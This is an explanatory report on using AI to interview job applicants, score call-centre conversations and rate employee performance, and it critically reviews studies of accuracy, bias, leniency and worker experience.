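Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter evaluated the interview, looked at the applicant's results on a language and reasoning test, and made the decision, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can score interviews.

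Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter, an increase of 12%. The share of all applicants who started work was 18% higher with the AI, and the share who stayed at least a month was 17% higher. Since both increases were larger than the increase in offers, the extra offers don't seem to have gone to people who soon left. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version of the paper that the productivity of those hired didn't decline.

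The AI interviews were slightly more likely to cover the required topics thoroughly (42%, compared with 39%), and they drew out more of the answers that predicted offers in human interviews. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the agent collected better information. But using the agent also changed the recruiters' task, because they reviewed interviews it had conducted, while recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had just conducted themselves. Recruiters in the AI group gave higher interview scores but relied less on them and more on the language test. Some of the gain may come from how recruiters judged the interviews rather than from what the agent asked.

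About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study was complete.

The experiment is strong evidence that an AI can conduct a structured interview for a job of this kind. Humans judged the answers, so the results give a company no evidence that an AI can score them.

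### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A legal complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplied the video interview platform, shows how a recorded interview can go wrong before any scoring begins. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, including Public Justice, filed it on 19 March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Public Justice, 2025). They acted for D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion.

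D.K. asked for captions written by a person, according to the complaint as summarized by New England Biz Law Update (2025). Intuit allegedly refused and told her that HireVue's software had subtitles. When the interview began, she found no subtitles and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which can be incomplete or wrong. She didn't get the promotion. She was told to "practice active listening" and to give more concise and direct answers, in feedback she believes a computer generated. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called the comment about listening "deeply offensive".

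HR Dive reports that the complaint also alleges HireVue's technology works worse for deaf and non-white speakers. Both companies have denied the allegations. The complaint describes two possible failures that require different evidence. First, software may have misheard or misjudged D.K.'s answers, which would depend on whether an AI scored her interview at all and how accurately it handled her speech. Second, she may not have been able to follow the questions properly, which could have spoiled her answers even if people did all the scoring. Testing speech recognition on applicants' answers would not detect this second problem.

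Letting applicants answer in writing would avoid some of these problems, but only if written answers are treated equally. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, describe a system built on GPT-4o that favors video answers and warns applicants that a written one will slightly lower their score. They tested it on applicants for a programming job. A deaf programmer who chose to write would lose points for the format, regardless of the answer's content.

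## Call-centre workers scored on every call

Software can score a call-centre worker on every call, whereas it usually scores a job applicant's interview only once. Call centres used to have a supervisor or trained reviewer listen to a sample, typically under 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). That study, carried out at Observe.AI, a company that sells automated call scoring, is the most detailed test of whether such scores depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the worker's name.

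### From a few calls to all of them

A language model receives a transcript of the call and a question from the employer's checklist, such as whether the agent (the worker who takes the call) greeted the customer. In Observe.AI's version, the model lists evidence for each criterion, combines it into a rationale, gives its confidence from 0 to 100 and answers yes or no. Some questions are factual, such as whether the agent read out a customer's date of birth before the customer had given it, while others need judgment, such as whether the agent listened actively. Under a separate instruction, the model writes coaching notes on the agent's strengths and weaknesses, each with a score out of 100.

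An employer can turn the answers into a percentage for each call, average the percentages over a month and rank the agents. An agent who passes 46 of 50 questions gets 92%, and one different answer changes the score by two points. The ranking may affect bonuses, promotion or who gets extra training.

Scoring every call removes the error that comes from judging an agent on a small sample. If an agent takes 400 calls a month and listens actively on 80% of them, a supervisor who hears ten calls chosen at random will typically misjudge that rate by about 13 percentage points, just because of which calls were chosen.

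Scoring every call makes an agent's average score more precise, but it doesn't remove the model's own mistakes. Observe.AI compared models' answers with the majority view of three trained annotators, on a set where about half of the correct answers were yes. Accuracy averaged 82%, ranging from 66% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, to 94% for Amazon's Nova Premier. If a model with 82% accuracy is wrong equally often in both directions, an agent who should pass 95% of calls will score 79%, and one who should pass 80% will score 69%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 points to about ten.

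### One call through Observe.AI's test

The February 2026 study used 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries, 30 checklist questions and 18 models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. The average call lasted about 20 minutes. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues varied 13 features that they thought should not affect the answers:

- **identity:** the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability;
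- **context:** the agent's past scores, earlier coaching notes and job title, the customer's status, and details such as the time of the call or the weather;
- **style:** how direct, polite, formal or empathetic the agent sounds.

In one example, an agent called Monica talks to a customer who wants to recover a payment apparently made to a scammer. Monica explains that the payment has gone through and that the customer can only ask the recipient to return it.

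GPT-4o first read the transcript and listed the lines that contained the agent's name, polite phrases and other relevant wording. To change the agent's apparent ethnicity, a model replaced "monica" with "dmitri volkov" in the opening line. To make Monica more polite, it rewrote five lines, so that a plain request for the last four digits of a debit card began "May I kindly ask". To add past scores, the researchers did not change the conversation but added a header, such as one showing that the agent's last ten reviews had risen from 65 to 80.

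Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then checked whether each rewritten conversation kept its meaning, and the researchers discarded any that failed. Finally, each of the 18 models scored the different versions separately. The study reports the flip rate (the share of pairs in which the yes-or-no answer changes) and, for the confidence and coaching scores, an average score difference:

score difference = sum of the gaps between the two scores in each pair, ignoring their sign ÷ all pairs

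Suppose a model answers that Monica listened actively, with a confidence of 90, and that Dmitri didn't, with a confidence of 70. That pair counts as one flip and a confidence difference of 20. If both confidences had been 80, the difference would have been zero even though the answers were opposite. When a feature has more than two versions, every pair is compared. Five religions make ten pairs, and if the model answers no for one religion and yes for the other four, four of the ten pairs flip.

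### What changed the answers

The models' average flip rates across the features ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives averages across all 18 models for the main features.

| What differed between the two versions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
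| Name and pronouns suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Empathy | 7.9% |
| Past scores | 9.0% |
| Religious name plus religious expressions | 9.2% |
| Customer's status | 9.6% |
| Ethnic name plus linguistic cues | 9.7% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

The agent's name alone had a fairly small effect. The effect was larger when the agent also used phrases that the researchers associated with an ethnic group or religion, such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues interpret this as a persistent implicit bias, but some of the rewritten lines changed more than the agent's apparent identity. In a version of Monica's call meant to signal a white agent, she tells a customer who may have lost money to a scam that such stories are "a dime a dozen". A reviewer could reasonably mark any agent down for saying that.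 The version meant to signal a disability adds an exchange in which Monica mentions trouble with background noise and the customer is kind about it.

The automatic check rejected 16% of the versions with ethnic cues and 20% of those with religious cues. Human reviewers agreed that about 98% of the rest kept their meaning. But several of the questions cover tact, which can differ between two conversations that convey the same information about a payment.

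The same problem affects the results for style. The researchers treat empathy as irrelevant to the yes-or-no answers, but their criteria for whether the customer had a good experience include "courteous or empathetic language" as supporting evidence. A more empathetic agent may therefore deserve a different answer to that question, though empathy shouldn't affect the answer to whether the agent resolved the problem.

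Earlier coaching notes had by far the largest effect. The paper's abstract attributes the 16.4% to "historical performance", but past scores alone changed only 9.0% of answers. The notes also changed the score for areas of improvement by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, compared with 14.9 for past scores. This looks like anchoring, in which an earlier judgment pulls a later one towards it. A human coach might sensibly write different advice after reading old notes, to see whether an agent had acted on them, but the notes have no bearing on whether the agent greeted the customer on the current call.

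An employer can keep an agent's history from affecting the checklist answers by showing the model that history only when it writes the coaching notes. Dialect and phrasing are harder to remove because they are part of the conversation being scored.

### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

To measure ordinary inconsistency, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also had each model score identical transcripts more than once. This baseline differs greatly between models:

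| Model | Average flip rate | Flip rate on identical transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 9.0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same flip rate. But DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers nearly as often when it rescored an unchanged transcript, so most of its flips come from its own inconsistency, while none of Haiku's do. Inconsistency also affects score differences. Changing the gender moved the models' stated confidence by 4.1 points on average, but rescoring the same transcript moved it by 3.4.

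The researchers conclude that the models respond systematically to the changes, because every model's flip rate exceeded its baseline. The evidence is convincing for Haiku and for the effect of coaching notes, but less so for DeepSeek-R1. The baselines in the table correspond to whole numbers of flips in 300 judgments, such as 27 for DeepSeek-R1. If that was the sample size, DeepSeek-R1's baseline has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between its baseline and its flip rate. Many of the individual models' results for politeness and formality correspond to whole numbers of flips in 121 comparisons, so those tests may have used far fewer than 3,000 transcripts.

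Rescoring identical transcripts is also too easy a baseline. Haiku ran with its randomness setting at zero, so it should give nearly the same answer to the same text every time. Any small edit could still change a borderline answer, even if the edit gives no information about the agent. A better control would replace a man's name with another man's name from the same ethnic group and count how often the answer changes.

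The nearest equivalent in the study is a header giving details such as the weather, the length of the queue or the agent's equipment. Eight of the models also scored 1,200 artificial transcripts, and adding such details changed 6.9% of their answers. Changing the apparent gender changed 6.4%, and changing names to suggest a different ethnicity or religion changed 5.7% and 5.4% respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because a header is a larger edit than a new name. But if the weather and the queue affect the answers as much as a name does, answers that change with the name are weak evidence of prejudice.

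Some of the differences between models also reversed on the artificial transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average flip rate of the 18 models tested on real calls, but the second-highest of the eight tested on artificial ones, at 9.8%. An employer that chose it for its fairness on the real calls might not get the same result on its own calls.

### Flips in both directions

Even a flip rate well above the right baseline doesn't show that a model disadvantages anyone in particular. Suppose two models each score 1,000 calls twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's:

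| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the man's name, fails with the woman's | 30 | 60 |
| Fails with the man's name, passes with the woman's | 30 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 6% | 6% |
| Women's pass rate compared with men's | the same | 6 points lower |

Observe.AI's two measures can't distinguish Model A, which is erratic, from Model B, which is biased against women, because both measures ignore the direction of a change. For the same reason, the study can't show whether critical coaching notes lower an agent's later scores, which is the obvious worry. To detect a bias against one group, the researchers would need to publish the pass rate for each version or count the flips in each direction.

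As with lesson ratings, averaging over many calls would largely cancel out Model A's errors but not Model B's penalty. Erratic answers can still do harm when a single call has serious consequences, for example if a model wrongly decides that an agent disclosed private medical information.

The method also can't detect errors in the transcript, because both versions of a call contain the same errors, except in the rewritten lines. Observe.AI's speech recognition had a word error rate of 11.2%, and one of Monica's lines consists only of the word "how". If the software mishears some accents more than others, as can happen with recorded interviews, agents with those accents could lose marks without the flip rate rising.

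### Telling the model to be fair

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then told eight of the models to treat every transcript as anonymous and to ignore identity, past performance and speaking style. The average flip rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell the most, by 4.2 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose by 0.3.

The study calls the gains modest, but Claude Sonnet 4's drop of 2.5 points is nearly half of its original 5.4%. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because the new instruction also required the models to answer no whenever the transcript lacked explicit evidence. That rule could make answers more consistent even if names influenced the models just as much. It could also lead to failing scores for agents who did something well without saying so, and the study doesn't report how accurate the models were under the new instruction.

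### What workers in British call centres report

Observe.AI's tests cover the software but not its effects on the people it scores. The best recent evidence on those effects comes from Britain, where Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices recorded constantly.

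Recording typically came with sentiment analysis, software that classifies a conversation as positive or negative. Some versions analyse only the words, while others also analyse the voice. The European Union bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices. Pannini and Benassi don't say which kinds the call centres used or whether any relied on language models, so the 81.3% can't be taken as the share of agents scored by a language model.

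Some workers said their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and developers usually assured them that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. Many of the union representatives suspected that it also assessed tone, and that it might penalize some accents or disadvantage neurodivergent staff.

A drop in scores doesn't prove any of these suspicions. The old scores may have been too high if supervisors were lenient or tended to choose good calls. Ordinary errors by the software would also lower good agents' scores most, because someone who nearly always passes has few failures that a mistake could turn into passes. The agent in the example who falls from 95% to 79% is such a case. An employer could check for these causes by having supervisors score a random sample of calls without seeing the software's results. If the supervisors also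 gave lower scores than before, the old sample probably had too many good calls. If they didn't, the software is probably too harsh.

According to the union representatives, measures based on sentiment can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%, which would be £120 for someone with a monthly bonus of £300. Pannini and Benassi give no average.

In some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score. In others this was difficult, and many managers seemed to understand little about how the software scored calls. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. Those workplaces may already have had better relations between staff and managers, so the interviews can't show that a right to review caused the difference. It is still a plausible cause, because a manager who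 listens to the call can fix the mistake and explain what the agent should do differently.

To challenge a score, workers also need to know what the employer records. The Communication Workers Union surveyed its members in telecoms and financial services in 2024 and published the results on its *T&FS* page on artificial intelligence. Of the respondents, 87% didn't know what data their employer collected about them, and only 5% had tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

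Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the software, too late for staff to influence its effect on pay or discipline. Unions can get involved sooner where the law helps them. In March 2025 Konecta Italia, an outsourcing company, signed Italy's first company-level agreement on AI with the communications union SLC-CGIL. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* attributes the union's bargaining power partly to Italian laws that require negotiation over new technology at work.

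### The Co-op Legal Services dispute

In October 2026, the Guardian reported that Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, was using a system from OpenAI to record, analyse and score calls about wills, probate and estates. According to a summary of the report in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), the system judged more than 50 aspects of each call, gave the call a percentage, and supplied pass and fail scores to managers, who used them to analyse staff performance.

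The system had been in use for only a couple of months and covered dozens of staff, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), which also draws on the Guardian's report. Managers used the data partly to look for ways to increase sales. A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". One employee objected to being monitored on "absolutely every word that you say" rather than through an occasional compliance check.

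The Co-op rejected the criticism. It told Rose that reviewing every conversation helped it keep standards consistent, meet its obligations to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and give staff better-informed coaching. It said human judgment remained central, that it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that a recent staff survey had contained no negative references to it. Tech Times UK reports that the company also described the system as a support tool that doesn't make decisions.

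The lack of complaints is weak evidence that staff are content, because the system was still new and people who fear a low score may not want to complain formally. The Guardian's account also relies on anonymous staff, who can describe how the monitoring feels but may not know how accurate it is. Neither side has published a comparison of the system's scores with those of trained reviewers.

The system makes more than 50 judgments per call. If it changed its answers on identical calls as often as the average model in Observe.AI's study, scoring a call again would change about two of those judgments. The Co-op's model and questions may produce more consistent answers, which the company could easily check by scoring a few hundred calls twice.

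Empathy would be harder to check. Some callers have recently lost a relative, and the Co-op says it uses AI partly to make sure that staff treat them with empathy. If the system reads only transcripts, it will miss a gentle voice or a well-judged silence, much as models that rate lessons from transcripts miss a teacher's smile. It could also give credit for a stock phrase of sympathy that sounded cold on the call. If the sales data counts towards the same percentage as care, an agent could get a lower score for rightly deciding not to offer a grieving caller another service.

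## Employee performance ratings

A yearly appraisal condenses an employee's work into one rating, often from 1 to 5, which can affect a bonus, a raise or a promotion. An employer can average the scores from a call-centre worker's conversations, but most office jobs don't produce hundreds of similar conversations. In those jobs, the manager has usually had to weigh very different kinds of evidence.

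Managers are known to rate employees leniently and to bunch their ratings in the middle of the scale. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) collected the distributions of ratings that earlier studies had found inside firms. On five-point scales, managers hardly ever use the bottom two categories, and they give most people the middle rating or the one above it. The leniency resembles the severity offsets found in marking, and economists call the bunching centrality bias. Together, they leave a rating with little information about who did well. Rilke and Sliwka ran three studies to test whether OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, since superseded, would rate people the same way.

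### Rating 500 chief executives

In the first study, GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500. The prompt gave only each executive's name and company, so the model could use only what it had learned in training. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave about 60% of the executives the middle rating, "meets expectations", and almost none the lowest.

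That result alone doesn't prove leniency, because there is no agreed measure of a chief executive's performance. Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a second scale, on which a 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 chief executives and a 1 meant the worst fifth. On this scale, a fifth of the executives should get each rating, even if nobody knows which rating each person should get. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to 0.2% of them, or one person, and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five executives at once, the share given a 1 rose to 0.8%, or four people.

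Ignorance could explain part of this, since a rater who knows little about someone does well to guess the middle. But such a rater would avoid the top and bottom categories equally, and GPT-5-mini avoided the top category less. Its average rating on the second scale was 3.57 when it should have been 3. Rating executives in groups spread the ratings out, mostly upwards, which raised the average further.

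Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its leniency from human writing, in which performance reviews and public comments about leaders tend to be positive. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. Later training to be agreeable could also have made the model lenient.

### Job applications written to order

The researchers needed job applications of known quality for the second study, so they had GPT-5-mini write applications of up to 200 words for three junior jobs. They told the model how good each application should be, from the bottom fifth of applicants to the top fifth. A separate session of the same model then rated the applications without being told the intended quality.

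When the model rated one application at a time on the ordinary scale, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. It rated the good ones more accurately. The table shows the average difference between its ratings and the intended quality. Rating every application 3 would have given an average error of 1.2.

| Scale | One at a time | Five at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.51 |
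| Ranked by fifths | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Rating five applications together made GPT-5-mini more accurate on both scales. The choice of scale had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on the distribution of ratings. With the ranked scale and groups of five, the model put about 20% of the applications in each category, as instructed, but its ratings were still off by about half a category.

An employer can't conclude that ratings are accurate just because they have the right spread. A model that ranked each group of five and gave one 5, one 4 and so on would match the target spread perfectly. But about a third of random groups of five contain nobody from the bottom fifth, and in those groups someone would get an undeserved 1. The risk is greater at work, where teams aren't random and a strong team may have no weak members. Rilke and Sliwka recommend having models rate several employees together,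 and their results support this, but an employer should mix people from different teams.

The applications were also easier to tell apart than real work would be, and GPT-5-mini had itself written the weak and strong examples it judged. One weak application was a single rambling sentence in which the applicant wanted the job "because I need a start in this field". In a strong one, the applicant claimed to be in the top 10% of the class and to have improved forecasts by up to 15%.

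### How far one result should move a rating

In the third study, the model had limited objective evidence. The data came from a 2024 experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, on ten pages of ten images each. Other MTurk participants acted as supervisors. They saw a worker's result on one random page and estimated the percentage of images the worker got right over all ten pages. They also knew that the average across 780 workers was 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

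Suppose a worker got three images right on the page. A rating of 30 would take that result at face value, but the page may have been unusually hard or the worker unlucky. A rating of 42.5 would ignore the result. The best estimate lies between the two, and Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, gives its position:

best estimate = average + k × (result − average)

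k = variance between workers ÷ (variance between workers + variance due to chance)

The variance between workers is 15.5², or about 240. A rough estimate of the variance due to chance treats each image as an independent try with a 42.5% chance of success. Scores on a page of ten images would then have a standard deviation of about 15.6 points from chance alone, or a variance of about 244. The two variances are nearly equal, so k is about 0.5 and the new rating should be 36, halfway between the average and the worker's result.

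GPT-5-mini came very close to this. Its ratings followed the formula 20.2 + 0.525 × result, which is the same as starting at 42.5 and moving 52.5% of the way towards the result. The human columns in this table describe the average supervisor and come from Rilke and Sliwka's regression.

| Images right on the page | Rough best estimate | GPT-5-mini | Supervisors, no bonus | Supervisors, bonus at stake |
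|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| 6 of 10 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 62 |
| 9 of 10 | 66 | 67 | 70 | 80 |

When no bonus was at stake, the average of supervisors' ratings was nearly as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, but individual supervisors were less accurate because they gave very different ratings to workers with the same page result. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings and 99% of the variation in the model's. Holding the noise in the page result constant, the model's error was smaller than a supervisor's by an average of 8.9 points without a bonus and 12.6 points with one. Averaging the ratings of several supervisors would remove much of their disadvantage when no bonus was at stake.

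Supervisors who knew that their rating set the worker's bonus gave ratings almost ten points higher, which earned the worker about 19 cents more. The same information had no effect on GPT-5-mini's ratings. An employer may welcome that, though managers are sometimes generous on purpose, to allow for something the numbers don't measure.

This is the model's best result in the three studies, but it is also the least like an appraisal, because the instruction supplied the average, the spread and the exact meaning of the rating, which was enough to calculate the ratings in a spreadsheet. Given the same evidence but the ordinary five-point labels, the model rated 56.5% of workers "meets expectations". With the ranked scale, its ratings were no longer lenient or bunched together.

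The example also shows that bunching isn't always a mistake. After one page, a perfectly rational rater's estimates would have only about 70% of the true spread between workers, because part of every unusual result is luck. Four pages averaging 30% would justify a rating of about 32. A manager who has seen little of someone's work should therefore stay near the average, but has no similar reason to be lenient. Telling the manager to spread the ratings out would only add error.

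Using an average as the starting point can also seem unfair to individuals. If a worker with three correct images belonged to a team that averaged 52.5% instead of 42.5%, with the same spread and k, the best estimate would be about 41 instead of 36. The higher rating would be more accurate on average, but two people with the same result would get different ratings because of their colleagues.

### Ratings of 744 pieces of work

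Office work seldom has correct answers to count, so researchers usually compare models with experts. In *From Text to Insight* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2026), Li, Zhou and Xu collected ratings of 744 pieces of text-based knowledge work from people and five models, and compared the ratings with the consensus of a separate panel of experts. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

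The best correlation between a model's ratings and the expert consensus was 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the human evaluators' averaged ratings. A single evaluator would probably do worse than 0.50, and most employees are rated by a single manager. Li, Zhou and Xu conclude that the models were comparable or superior to human raters and more consistent, and they recommend using the models to supplement human judgment.

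The best of several models had a moderate lead over the averaged ratings. Its correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ratings accounts for about 38% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 25% for the averaged ratings' correlation of 0.50. An employer choosing a model in advance might not pick the best one. If the experts and the models both favored polished reports, that would raise the correlation whether or not such reports are more useful to the company.

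The paper's 2024 preprint tested only GPT-4 and found it prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises the ratings of others. The 2026 article reports a 35.6% decline for GPT-4 but minimal susceptibility in newer models. That improvement may not hold elsewhere. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in twelve models that scored essays. Its measure, the correlation between scores for different traits after accounting for overall quality, averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The measure was unstable, since the same human raters had values of 0.00–0.26 in one analysis and 0.36–0.59 in another. Comparisons of halo between studies that use different methods are therefore close to meaningless, and an employer would have to test its own model on its own rating form.

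### Work that leaves no text

Rilke and Sliwka's third study and *From Text to Insight* both concern rating a result or a finished piece of work. The latter, a 2024 preprint, described the models' scope as limited to "specific forms of performance evaluation". A yearly appraisal is also supposed to cover how someone worked with colleagues, the circumstances they faced and what they did that nobody recorded.

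Suppose a language model rates the reports that two analysts write in a year. Ana finishes 20, with an average rating of 4.0, and Ben finishes 12, with an average of 3.6. Ben also trains two new colleagues, covers for a sick colleague, and persuades a client by phone not to leave. Even if every rating is accurate, Ben could have had the better year. Rating more reports or using a better model wouldn't correct this, because the reports don't show Ben's other work.

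An employer could give the model notes from Ben's manager and comments from his colleagues, but the model would then be rating other people's descriptions of Ben. If his manager writes generous notes about everyone, the notes will bring back the leniency that the software was supposed to remove. If his manager never heard about the phone call, it will still be missing from the notes.

*Comparative Study of Artificial Intelligence Accuracy on Project Team Member Assessment* (Hutajulu, Simanjuntak and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings of 32 team members at an Indonesian training organization with those of its personnel department. The department had assessed each person's communication, experience and technical skills. The researchers gave five models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2) the same written information about each person, based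 on interviews. All five gave higher scores than the department did, and their communication scores showed almost no agreement with the department's. This is unsurprising because a written profile contains little evidence of how someone speaks, although the department's scores may also have been inaccurate.

Hutajulu and colleagues found some evidence that language models can rate employees more accurately than the employees' own department. In their study of 32 people, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the share of each person's trainees who graduated, and GLM's had one of 0.67. ChatGPT's scores had no meaningful relationship with graduation, and the department's had a correlation of −0.49. Hutajulu and colleagues sensibly argue that employers should check ratings against outcomes rather than against human raters, but their own figures need caution. With 32 people, a correlation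 of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.84, and the highest of several correlations in a small sample is likely to be inflated. The models also saw each person's project achievements. If those included results from the same programme, the models were partly predicting results they had been given. The department's correlation may be negative because it judged badly or because it sent its best people to the hardest groups.

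### Who wrote the work?

Now that employees also use AI, the rating of a report is weaker evidence about the person who submitted it. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) describes a survey of 200 directors and senior managers that Nielsen conducted for monday.com, which sells work-management software. In Singapore, 63% of business leaders said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution, the highest share among the seven countries surveyed. Chris Jordan of monday.com said appraisals risked rewarding how polished the work looked and how quickly it arrived.

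Better agreement with experts can't solve this problem, because the experts read the same report. If Ana asked a chatbot for an excellent analysis and changed two sentences, a model and an expert panel might both give it a 5. That rating could be right for the analysis but wrong as a measure of Ana's own performance. In an extreme case, Rilke and Sliwka's second study, the strong applications got high ratings even though the applicants and their achievements didn't exist.

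In the Singapore survey, 87% of respondents had adjusted their staff evaluations. Of those, 79% now placed more value on how well someone instructs an AI, and 75% rewarded how often someone uses it. Only 63% gave more weight to critical thinking. Frequency of use is easy to count but a poor measure of contribution, as Jordan also pointed out. An employee who uses AI for every email may be adding work for the colleague who has to check it.

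Jordan proposes that companies record who framed the problem, who challenged the AI's answer and who made the final decision, then appraise people on those points. His company sells software that could keep such records, but the idea is sound. These records would give a manager evidence about Ana's judgment that the finished report doesn't contain. A simpler check is to ask her to explain the analysis and defend its weakest step.

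### Drafting a review and setting the rating

How much a language model influences a rating depends largely on what the manager asks it to do. If a manager has already decided on a 3 and asks the model to turn some notes into two readable paragraphs, the prose may be bland or wrong, but the rating is still the manager's. If the manager first asks for a summary of the year's emails and reports, the model's selection can influence the rating even without a proposed number. If the model does propose a number, the manager may stay close to it, much as old coaching notes influenced the models that scored calls.

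Surveys often don't distinguish between these uses. *The State of AI in HR 2026* has the clearest figures on company adoption. For this report, SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their HR department had adopted AI. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. Performance management was not among the top four, and the fourth, employee experience, was at 14%, so probably no more than 14% used AI for performance management. This use was relatively more common in small and midsize organizations than in very large ones. Over half of respondents said they didn't formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded.

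Managers may also use a chatbot without telling HR. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, from October 2026, reports a Headway survey in which 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but the questions and respondents may have differed, so the drop isn't good evidence of a decline. Neither figure shows how many managers let a model choose the rating. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, lists drafting performance reviews among the tasks that employers might automate, which is a much smaller step than automating the judgment.

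Some surveys suggest far heavier use. *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (Sweeney, 2026) cites a 2025 Resume Builder poll of more than 1,300 managers, in which 91% used AI to assess performance and a majority used it to decide raises, promotions, layoffs and dismissals. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Headway's unless most of the managers polled were already regular AI users. "Using AI to decide" could also mean anything from asking a chatbot's opinion to accepting its answer. This difference is especially important in discipline and dismissal, where the law may set limits.

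People who study appraisals disagree about whether even drafting is acceptable. Tiffany Keller Hansbrough, a leadership researcher at Binghamton University, told Sweeney that AI could compile data and improve the tone of a manager's feedback but shouldn't write comments on an employee's performance, because it "didn't see the performance". But for a manager with thirty reviews to write, a draft based on careful notes may be better than two hurried lines. Her objection is strongest when the notes have little detail and the model fills the gaps with plausible praise or criticism.

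Companies disclose little about how they divide evaluations between AI and managers. Sweeney names JPMorganChase and SAP among those using AI in evaluations, for purposes ranging from analysing data to developing improvement plans. Tailor Brands, which helps people start businesses, gives more detail. Its software scores every customer support exchange every day, and managers use the results in weekly meetings and annual reviews. Tom Lahat, a co-founder, said he wants to know that managers have reviewed the results and given "actual feedback".

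Tailor Brands' managers typically read an employee's highest- and lowest-scoring exchanges. This is a sensible way to find material for coaching, and it may catch some bad scoring mistakes, such as a very low score for a helpful reply. But managers wouldn't see an excellent reply that the software scored as average. They might find it if they also read a few exchanges chosen at random, before seeing the scores.

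## How people change when a machine judges them

Customer support staff, students and job applicants can start to write for the software when they know it scores their work. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from work produced for human readers. The psychology students at the three English universities wrote for their lecturers, and the TOEFL candidates of 2006 and 2007 wrote for trained raters. Software scores that match human scores on such work may match them less closely once people write for the software.

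*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human to do so. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

### How much people changed

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Half learned that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and half that a person would. They then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically". The table gives average analytical scores from four of the studies, on a scale from 1 to 7.

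| Setting | Participants | AI assessor | Human assessor | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real job advertisement on Upwork, a freelancing site | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
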